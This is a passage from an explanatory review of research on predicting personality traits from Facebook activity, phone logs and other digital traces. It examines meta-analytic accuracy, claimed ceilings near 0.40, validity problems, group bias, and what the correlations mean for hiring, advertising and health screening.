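Of the 23 Facebook studies, 17 used myPersonality. Marengo and Montag used a model that allows for this overlap and found that the source of the data explained almost none of the variation in results. But with so few studies from other sources, their analysis could hardly have detected a difference. The four studies with entirely separate data averaged 0.08, 0.15, 0.42 and 0.67 over the traits they measured, so we don't really know how well the 0.34 holds for other Facebook users.

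When a study had tried several models, Marengo and Montag used the most accurate one for each trait in their Facebook analysis. This raises the average, because the best of several results is partly due to luck. With 400 people, a correlation of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.05, and the best of ten equally good models would look up to 0.07 more accurate than it is. The gain is smaller in practice, since all ten models are usually tested on the same people. Hinds and Joinson pooled 534 results from 42 studies, about 13 per study, whereas Marengo and Montag used one per trait from each study. Hinds and Joinson probably included weaker models along with the best, which may partly explain their lower average.

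Both Azucar and colleagues and Marengo and Montag report that accuracy improves when a model combines several types of data or includes demographics such as age and gender. In the Facebook analysis each of these raised the correlation by about 0.24, a very large gain. But the gain comes mostly from three small studies, which can be picked out from the results listed in the paper:

| Studies that included demographics | People | Tested on held-out people | Average r |
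|---|---|---|---|
| Wald and colleagues, 2012 | 537 | no | 0.67 |
| Markovikj and colleagues, 2013 | 250 | no | 0.66 |
| Golbeck and colleagues, 2011 | 167 | yes | 0.56 |
| Baik and colleagues, 2016 (extraversion only) | 565 | yes | 0.42 |
| Farnadi and colleagues, 2016 | 3,731 | yes | 0.22 |

The largest study has the lowest accuracy, well below the pooled average. Another study, of 5,670 people, combined Likes, words and pictures without demographics, and its accuracy averaged 0.17. Adding data may well help, but these results look more like overfitting in small samples.

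Marengo and Montag also found that studies with cross-validation were no less accurate than studies without it. The estimated difference was 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.24, so the data are compatible with a large effect in either direction. The six studies without cross-validation include some of the highest results and the lowest, an average of −0.14 from 69 people.

Twelve studies had at least 1,000 people, used cross-validation and gave a result for every trait. All 12 used data from myPersonality, and their unweighted average accuracy is 0.31, with a range of 0.17 to 0.43. Two of them used the same kind of data, counts of activity such as posts and friends, but reported different results for extraversion. One, with 5,000 people, reported 0.57, and the other, with samples of up to 45,565, reported 0.31. Differences in method therefore matter a great deal, even among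 people who took the same quiz on the same platform.

### The strongest correlation on the phone

The phone studies are smaller, averaging 387 people, and only four of the 21 supplied predictions from a model. For the other 17, Marengo, Elhai and Montag used the strongest correlation between any single feature and the trait, ignoring its sign, as the best available substitute for a full model's accuracy.

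A study's strongest single correlation can understate the accuracy of a good model, which combines many features. It can also overstate it, because the strongest of many correlations is partly luck. If 50 features were all unrelated to openness, the strongest correlation in a sample of 100 people would still average about 0.25, the same as the pooled figure for that trait. With 387 people it would average 0.13. The phone studies had between 32 and 2,418 participants, so chance probably accounts for much of the result in some and little in others.

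The four studies that built models reported higher correlations than the rest, by 0.24 for extraversion and 0.27 for agreeableness. If all 21 studies counted equally, the four would average about 0.46 for agreeableness. One of them, the PhoneStudy paper, reported 0.05 for that trait, so the other three would have to average about 0.6, which is hard to believe.

Marengo, Elhai and Montag searched only for published work and found that small studies tended to report larger correlations, which suggests that weak results from small samples went unpublished. They calculated that it would take at least 1,212 unpublished studies with no effect to cancel the result for any trait. That makes it very unlikely that phone data is unrelated to personality, but it doesn't show how large the correlations are. When a study mentioned a non-significant result without giving the number, they counted it as zero,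 which pulled their estimates down.

The 0.35 for extraversion seems the most reliable of the phone figures, since PhoneStudy's figure was 0.37 and the result from the Danish students corresponded to about 0.4. For agreeableness and neuroticism, the careful single study is probably a better guide than the pooled 0.24.

### Human judges and the 2015 result

Hinds and Joinson found that human judges agreed with self-reports more closely than computers did on average. The 2015 study of Likes had found the reverse, with agreement of 0.56 for the model and 0.49 for friends. The results for human judges are similar, since the friends' 0.49 falls within Hinds and Joinson's pooled human range of 0.38 to 0.57. The findings differ mainly for computers, with agreement of 0.56 in the Likes study and 0.30 in Hinds and Joinson's.

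The 2015 model was trained on tens of thousands of volunteers, many of whom had hundreds of Likes and had answered 100 questions, while the pooled average includes models built on a few dozen people or on colours in photographs. The 2015 study therefore compared an unusually good model with ordinary friends, whereas Hinds and Joinson compared ordinary models with ordinary judges. The Facebook meta-analysis lists the 2015 study with an average of 0.43 for a subset of 1,919 people, which is lower than the study's headline figure.

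Corrections for unreliability also complicate the comparison. The 0.56 and 0.49 appear to be corrected. Hinds and Joinson label their figures ρ, which in meta-analyses often means a corrected correlation but can also just mean an estimate for the whole population. If only the human figures were corrected, and the questionnaires and the judges' forms both had a reliability of 0.75, the uncorrected human range would be 0.29 to 0.43. The computers' 0.30 would then be near the bottom of the human range instead of below it.

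It also matters who the judges are and how many there are. Spouses judge better than colleagues do, so a pooled human figure will rise or fall with the share of judges who know the person well. And averaging several judges cancels some of their individual errors. If each judge's ratings correlate r with the self-report, and any two judges' ratings correlate c with each other, the average of k judges reaches

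r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × c)

If each judge's accuracy is 0.30 and judges' ratings correlate 0.30 with one another, the average of two judges' ratings reaches an accuracy of 0.37, and the average of ten reaches 0.49. *Is Impression Management Through Status Updates Successful?*, a study of posts on Chinese social networks, compared readers' ratings of the writers with the impression the writers thought they were making. For extraversion, the correlation was 0.17 for single readers and 0.29 for the average of several. A meta-analysis that mixes single and averaged ratings will overstate the typical individual judge's accuracy.

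Comparisons on the same volunteers avoid some of these problems, but few exist. In the studies of Likes and of posts, friends rated the volunteers on only a ten-item form. These comparisons suggest that a model with plenty of data can match friends using such a short form, although the average published model is less accurate than the average human judge.

### Is there a ceiling near 0.40?

In 1968 Mischel noted that traits rarely correlate more than about 0.3 with what people do in a particular situation. Psychologists came to call the usual range the "personality coefficient", now often given as 0.2 to 0.4. Azucar and colleagues describe their results as in line with this "correlational upper-limit" for behaviour, and Marengo, Elhai and Montag make a similar comparison. These comparisons don't prove that more data could not raise correlations above 0.40.

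However, the old limit describes one behaviour at a time, whereas these models combine hundreds. The formula for judges also works for behaviours if they are all equally informative. Ten unrelated behaviours that each correlate 0.15 with a trait would together reach 0.47. If they correlate 0.20 with each other, ten reach 0.28, fifty reach 0.32, and no number of them can exceed 0.34 (0.15 / √0.20). This kind of ceiling applies when the added behaviours are similar to those already collected. It would explain why each additional Like added less than the one before, and it would rise if researchers found behaviours that reflect the trait in a different way.

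Questionnaire error lowers every figure in the table, but it can't explain why they stop at 0.40. If a model predicted the true trait perfectly, its correlation with the questionnaire would fall to 0.40 only if the questionnaire's reliability were as low as 0.16. In practice, correcting for the error or using a much longer questionnaire raises correlations of this size by only 0.06 or 0.07.

The chatbot experiment is the best evidence that the data are the main limit on accuracy. Changing only the chatbot's instructions raised the average correlation from 0.12 to 0.44, with 0.64 for the best trait. Although the chatbot was in effect interviewing people, the result shows that text on the right topics, which everyday traces mostly don't cover, can predict self-report scores at correlations well above 0.40.

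Some passive results already exceed the supposed limit of 0.40. Predictions of openness from Facebook posts reached a correlation of 0.46 among people who had answered 100 questions. It is unknown whether combining sources would raise accuracy much further. Marengo, Elhai and Montag suggest collecting phone and social media data from the same users, which would show how much the two overlap. Accuracy presumably has some limit short of a perfect correlation, because people know things about themselves that never show in behavior a device can record. Nobody has measured that limit, and 0.40 is better read as a description of the studies done so far.

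### Which traits are easiest from which source

The table shows results from one large study for each source. The studies used different questionnaires, so comparing traits within a row is safer than comparing rows.

| Source | People | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Likes | 54,373 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
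| Facebook posts | 71,556 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Phone logs | 624 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.05 | not significant |
| Ratings of music excerpts | 17,904 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Profile pictures | 429 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Costello (2020), in *Human and Computerized Personality Inferences From Digital Footprints on Twitter*, uses two older theories of how people judge one another to explain when such inferences succeed. The trait has to produce cues in that particular setting, and the judge, human or computer, has to know what the cues mean. Training a model on data from thousands of people meets the second condition fairly well, so most of the differences in accuracy between sources probably come from how well the trait shows up in each one.

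Openness is largely a matter of interests, which Likes and music record directly. Extraversion involves contact with other people, which phones log. In the phone meta-analysis, using call and text records raised the correlation for extraversion by 0.14 but did not significantly improve it for any other trait. Conscientiousness shows in timing and regularity, which a phone records more fully than a profile does. Phone logs are the only source in the table that predicted conscientiousness better than openness.

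Agreeableness is hard to predict from almost every data source. In the pooled Facebook data it had the lowest correlation (0.28), significantly below those for extraversion (0.39) and openness (0.38). The other differences between traits in that data could be due to chance. Posts predict agreeableness best, probably because their words show how someone treats people.

Human judges agreed with self-reports least on neuroticism, at 0.38. *Student-teacher agreement on personality traits and social competencies during early adolescence* cites a finding by John and Robins that raters agree more about traits that are easy to observe and not seen as especially good or bad, such as extraversion. Neuroticism is hard to observe and unflattering. A model trained on Facebook posts can still reach 0.35, because it learns from thousands of people which phrases go with high scores, even when no single post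 would seem anxious to a reader.

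## Whether the inferred scores measure personality

Almost every accuracy figure so far measures agreement with a questionnaire, which psychologists call *convergent validity*. A new personality test also needs scores that stay fairly steady over time, distinguish the five traits from one another (*discriminant validity*), remain accurate for new people in new settings, and relate to things like friendships or health in the way the trait does.

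Novikov and colleagues, in *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment*, looked for such evidence in 220 papers published since 2017. Most papers reported only how well the predictions agreed with the scores used for training. Only 44 reported using separate data for training the model, choosing its settings and testing it. From 24 of these, Novikov and colleagues put the best credible correlations with self-reports between 0.42 and 0.48, depending on the trait. They warn against treating the predictions as estimates of the original traits, because two questionnaires for the same Big Five trait usually correlate between 0.6 and 0.9.

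The 0.48 for openness comes from a paper listed among those reporting corrected correlations, so the uncorrected figure is probably lower. Agreement between two questionnaires is a harsh standard, though, because the same person answers similar questions both times. Friends' ratings usually fall below 0.6 as well, and psychologists accept them as a measure of personality. The other tests therefore have to settle whether the inferred scores measure personality, because agreement of about 0.4 doesn't.

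### Stability over time

In the abstract of their review, Novikov and colleagues describe inferred traits as less stable than self-reported ones. They base this on one study, in which Li and colleagues predicted personality from recordings of brain activity and recorded some participants again 19 to 78 days later. The two sets of predictions agreed less well than two sets of questionnaire scores did. Brain recordings are not digital traces, and Novikov and colleagues had excluded this study from their accuracy comparison because its data processing drew on the whole dataset. In their conclusion, they write that stability has been tested too rarely to support any judgment.

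The Facebook posts that Park and colleagues analysed are better evidence. Scores inferred from the language of the posts correlated 0.61 after a year. Questionnaire scores still correlate at that level after several years, so the language scores seem to drift faster, though not by much.

The "test-retest" figures that Zhu and colleagues report for a language model show only that it gives similar scores when it rates the same interviews again. A person's trait score should also stay similar when they say something new.

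### Five traits that blur together

The evidence on discriminant validity is stronger, and it suggests that inferred scores separate traits less well than questionnaires do. Among Park and colleagues' users, the average correlation between two different traits, ignoring signs, was 0.19 on the questionnaire and 0.29 in the language scores. Novikov and colleagues found the same pattern in two studies of faces and profile pictures, where some inferred traits were more closely related to other inferred traits than to the questionnaire scores they were supposed to match.

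They also cite a study of software developers by Calefato and colleagues, who inferred the Big Five with an existing tool and then ran a principal component analysis, a close relative of the SVD used on Likes. The first two components accounted for 72% of the variation. Two components would account for 40% if the five traits were unrelated, but traits measured by questionnaire overlap too. Applying the same analysis to the correlations that Park and colleagues report gives 57% for the questionnaire and 63% for the language scores. Inference does blur the traits together, but by less than the 72% suggests.

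The same cheerful words seem to raise inferred scores on several traits at once. If a researcher finds that inferred conscientiousness is correlated with a happy marriage, they can't tell whether the link is with being organised or being cheerful.

Lynn and colleagues, also in the review, checked whether models rely on sensible cues. They asked two personality researchers to mark the passages that revealed most about a writer and compared these with the passages a model had weighted heavily. The experts and the model agreed for openness and agreeableness, but for the other three traits their agreement was no better than chance.

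### New texts and new people

Researchers can give the same questionnaire to a new group of people, but a trained model relies on cues that the new group's traces often lack. An and Levitan trained models on Facebook texts and on transcribed speech, then tested each on the other kind. Accuracy fell from 67% to 60% in one case and from 61% to 53% in the other. If half the people were in each class, these drops correspond to correlations falling from about 0.51 to 0.31 and from about 0.34 to 0.09.

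Akrami and colleagues had a worse result. They trained a model on forum posts that psychology students had rated for personality and tested it on two sets of texts by people who had answered a questionnaire. R² was below zero for every prediction, meaning the model did worse than guessing the average. But the test used a different kind of text and a different kind of score from the training data, and the model may still have ranked people fairly well.

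Transfer can work, as when Siddique and Fung found that a model working across languages beat a single-language one on three of five traits. But accuracy more typically falls, as when the same word model did about half as well on Twitter as on Facebook. A published model is therefore likely to be less accurate on a new source than reported.

### Links with things outside the questionnaire

Suppose an inferred score relates to an outcome only because it partly measures the trait. Its correlation with the outcome should then be

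expected r = (r between inferred and questionnaire scores × r between questionnaire and outcome) / reliability

where the reliability is the questionnaire's. The table applies this to four of the Park and colleagues outcomes, assuming a reliability of 0.75.

| Outcome | Trait | r with questionnaire score | r with inferred score | Expected r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | Extraversion | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
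| Liberal politics | Openness | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Number of Facebook friends | Extraversion | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Recent visits to a doctor | Conscientiousness | −0.05 | 0.12 | −0.02 |

In the first two rows the inferred score behaves like a noisy version of the questionnaire, since a gap of 0.04 could be due to chance among the 756 people who gave their politics. The other two gaps are too large to be due to chance. People with many friends probably write about them, so the model picks up the number of friends directly as well as through extraversion. The reason for the link between inferred conscientiousness and doctor visits is less obvious, but age or gender could explain it.

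These are some of the larger mismatches. The two kinds of score gave correlations with the same sign for 60 of the 70 pairs of traits and outcomes, and most of the exceptions were close to zero. Results from other studies are less consistent. Calefato and colleagues found that developers with higher inferred agreeableness were more likely to become contributors to Apache software projects, while Kern and colleagues found that top contributors on the code-sharing site GitHub tended to score low on it. Kern's team could also use Twitter users' inferred profiles to distinguish ten occupations with over 70% accuracy. But people tweet about their work, so the profiles may differ between occupations because of job-related words rather than personality.

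Novikov and colleagues cite Carlson and Herdman's recommendation not to use a substitute measure that correlates below 0.5 with the original, because the two may relate to outcomes quite differently. Nearly all inferred scores correlate below 0.5 with the original measure. Even when the two measures correlated at only 0.3, their correlations with the outcome differed by less than 0.1 in 45% of the cases Carlson and Herdman collected. But a researcher with only the inferred score can't know which cases those are.

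### What counts as the right answer

Tay, Woo and colleagues (2020), in *Psychometric and Validity Issues in Machine Learning Approaches to Personality Assessment*, raised the more basic problem that researchers treat the questionnaire as the "ground truth" even though it is itself an imperfect measure. They also asked how personality causes differences in the scores. A student's posts about exams may raise a score for conscientiousness just because it is exam season. They also questioned whether evidence of validity from one platform or population applies to another.

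*Machine Learning Approach to Personality Assessment and Its Application to Personnel Selection* (Ock and An, 2021) reprints the same team's pooled results for social media text. Scores from methods that don't rely on a fixed dictionary correlated with self-reports at 0.24 to 0.29, but there were only four or five studies per trait. The interval for openness runs from 0.06 to 0.50.

There seems to be no direct reply to the critique, but later researchers have run some of the tests it asked for. In *How well can an AI chatbot infer personality?* (Fan, Sun and colleagues, 2023), 1,444 students answered 300 questions and talked to a chatbot for 20 to 30 minutes. The inferred scores were acceptably reliable, had a structure similar to the questionnaire's and correlated with its scores at 0.48 on average. They did less well at separating traits, since scores for different traits correlated with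 each other at 0.35 on average. They were also only weakly related to outcomes such as grades and classmates' ratings of the students' adjustment to college. Even scores from an interview designed to draw out personality therefore had the same two weaknesses as scores from passive traces.

### Reading the gap as pretence

If neither the questionnaire nor the model is the truth, a difference between them is hard to interpret. Bailey, Matz and colleagues (2020), in *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being*, interpreted it as a sign that people present an idealised self online. For 10,560 myPersonality users, they put the self-reported and inferred scores on a common scale and computed the distance between the two profiles:

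authenticity = −√Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the self-reported score on trait i, yᵢ is the score inferred from Likes or posts, and the sum runs over the five traits. People with smaller distances were slightly more satisfied with life. The standardised effect was 0.113 for Likes and 0.085 for posts.

Model error alone produces such distances. When two standardised scores correlate at r, their average squared difference is 2(1 − r). Bailey and colleagues give an accuracy of 0.56 for Likes, so the average squared difference is 0.88 per trait and 4.4 over five traits, which gives a typical distance of about 2.1. The typical distance from a random stranger's profile would be about 3.2. So even if nobody pretended, the average user would seem to be about two-thirds as far from their own profile as from a stranger's.

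Model error can also produce a link with life satisfaction. Predictions pull people towards the average, so someone with extreme questionnaire scores tends to have a larger distance between their questionnaire and predicted scores. If people with extreme scores are also less satisfied, the distance will predict satisfaction. Bailey and colleagues controlled for extremeness and for the five self-reported traits, which cut the effects to 0.050 and 0.032. The remaining effects account for less than 0.3% of the differences in life satisfaction. They could still come from error if the model is less accurate for some kinds of people, such as those who post little, and those people are less satisfied.

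The direction of the gap also fits poorly with the idea that people idealise their profiles. People who rated themselves more favourably on the questionnaire than their Facebook behaviour suggested tended to be less satisfied. If they had polished their profiles, their Facebook behaviour would have looked more favourable than their questionnaire answers.

Bailey and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 90 students spent one week posting authentically and one week posting an idealised version of themselves. Their mood was somewhat better after the authentic week (p = 0.046), but their life satisfaction did not change. This is some evidence that authentic posting feels better, but the researchers didn't use a model to score the posts, so the experiment doesn't test whether the distance measures authenticity.

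Scoring those posts would be a good way to test whether the distance reflects pretence. If it does, the distance should grow in the week when students idealise themselves, and in the direction of the person they say they would like to be. Collecting more Likes or posts would reduce model error but not pretence. Researchers could also ask for ratings from friends who know the person offline and from strangers who see only the profile. If the friends agree with the questionnaire and the strangers agree with the model, the profile is probably misleading. If both groups agree with the questionnaire, the model is probably wrong.

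Both scores could also be right. Tay, Woo and colleagues suggest in a later paper that people may have a somewhat different personality online, just as some are more reserved at work than at home.

### Unequal accuracy

That later paper, *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias*, describes unequal treatment of groups as a fault in measurement. A model is biased if people from two groups with the same questionnaire score get different predictions, or if it is more accurate for one group than for the other. A difference in group averages does not by itself show bias. Women on average describe themselves as more agreeable than men do, and a model that reproduces this difference may be correct.

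The bias can enter at several points:

- **The questionnaire.** If men and women use its scale differently, the model learns the difference, and a check against the same questionnaire won't reveal it.
- **Behaviour.** Chinese and American users may express politeness in different words.
- **The software that turns behaviour into numbers.** Speech recognition makes more mistakes with dialects, and a program that scores the transcript for emotion passes those mistakes on to the personality model.
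- **Training.** A model trained mostly on one group will favour the cues that work for that group.

There are fewer measured examples of group differences in accuracy than possible causes of them. Peters and Matz found that GPT-4's errors differed by gender, though its correlations with self-reports did not. Gladstone and colleagues, who inferred personality from spending records, found no difference in accuracy by age or salary, but lower accuracy for people in very deprived areas. A lower correlation can also mean that a group's members are more alike on the trait, so researchers need to compare the spread of scores in each group before attributing the difference to the model.

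A model can treat groups unequally even if its average prediction is right for each group. Suppose two groups have the same distribution of extraversion scores, but the model's predictions correlate with those scores at 0.40 in one group and 0.20 in the other. If the predictions minimise error, their standard deviation in each group is the scores' standard deviation multiplied by that correlation. An employer who shortlists everyone predicted to score at least half a standard deviation of the actual scores above average will then pick about 106 of every 1,000 people in the first group and 6 of every 1,000 in the second.

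### Choosing 100 people out of 1,000

Suppose an organisation wants the 100 most neurotic people out of 1,000 and has only inferred scores. Assuming the inferred and questionnaire scores are jointly normal, the table shows how many of its 100 picks would be among the 100 highest scorers on the questionnaire, and how many would score below average on it.

| Method | r | Picks in the real top 100 | Picks below average |
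|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Inferred scores, less accurate group | 0.20 | 17 | 36 |
| Inferred scores, typical accuracy | 0.30 | 22 | 29 |
| Inferred scores, good model | 0.40 | 27 | 23 |
| Same questionnaire taken again | 0.75 | 51 | 3 |

At a correlation of 0.30, close to the pooled average for digital traces, the model correctly identifies 22 people, compared with 10 expected by chance. The people it picks score, on average, about half a standard deviation above the mean.

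That can be enough for an advertiser. If the most neurotic tenth of people buy a sleep aid at a rate of 3 per 1,000 and everyone else at 1 per 1,000, a random audience buys at 1.2 per 1,000 and the chosen audience at about 1.4. The people chosen wrongly see an advertisement they don't need. It can also be enough for research on groups, if the sample is large. The measured link between a trait and an outcome shrinks to about 30% of its true size, so a study needs roughly 11 times as many people to detect it. This assumes the model's errors are unrelated to the outcome, and the doctor visits above show that they may not be.

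An employer who rejected the 100 would turn away 78 people who don't belong in the top group, 29 of them calmer than average. Ock and An point out that there is hardly any evidence on whether such scores predict job performance, though professional standards for hiring tests require such evidence. In *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring*, the scores a chatbot inferred for 159 people were less affected by people's wish to look good than questionnaire scores were, but they did not significantly predict real-world outcomes.

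A health service that offered support to the 100 would miss 78 of the people with the highest scores. Some of the 22 it reached would not need help, because a high neuroticism score is not a diagnosis.

It would help if the model could flag its doubtful ratings. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites work by Piastra and Catellani in which ChatGPT's ratings of written texts correlated about 0.25 to 0.40 with personality scores, but its stated confidence was a poor indicator of which ratings were right.

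### People and traces that passive inference misses

Some people leave too little data to score. Bailey and colleagues required at least 20 Likes or 500 words. Of the 4,824 people in Park and colleagues' test group, only 331 wrote the required 1,000 words in both the first and the last half-year of the study. Published accuracy figures therefore apply to active users. A regression given almost no data still returns a score, usually near the average, so the score alone can't be used to tell whether a person is average or has left little data.

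Others hide things on purpose. They can delete posts, keep a second account or add decoys, as in the playlist study. But people may find it hard to keep up a different self. In the first week of Bailey's experiment, students told to idealise themselves rated their posts about as authentic as the other group rated theirs (5.55 against 5.56 out of 7). An applicant who expects an employer to read their account has a stronger motive to hide things. Researchers have mostly trained their models on volunteers who had no reason to hide anything.

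Shared devices combine the activity of several people. Suppose 60% of the activity on a family tablet comes from a mother and 40% from her son, and their traits are unrelated. A model whose scores correlate at 0.40 with the traits of single users would then correlate at about 0.33 with hers and 0.22 with his. The account also has only one name on it, so the son's games may count towards the mother's score.

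Platforms also change what a trace means. In 2012 a Facebook Like was a public statement to friends, which may partly explain its link with personality. After Facebook made Likes private by default, friends learned much less from them. Similarly, a post drafted by a chatbot reveals less about how its owner writes. A model that isn't retrained still produces scores in the same range, so only new questionnaires from current users would reveal its loss of accuracy.
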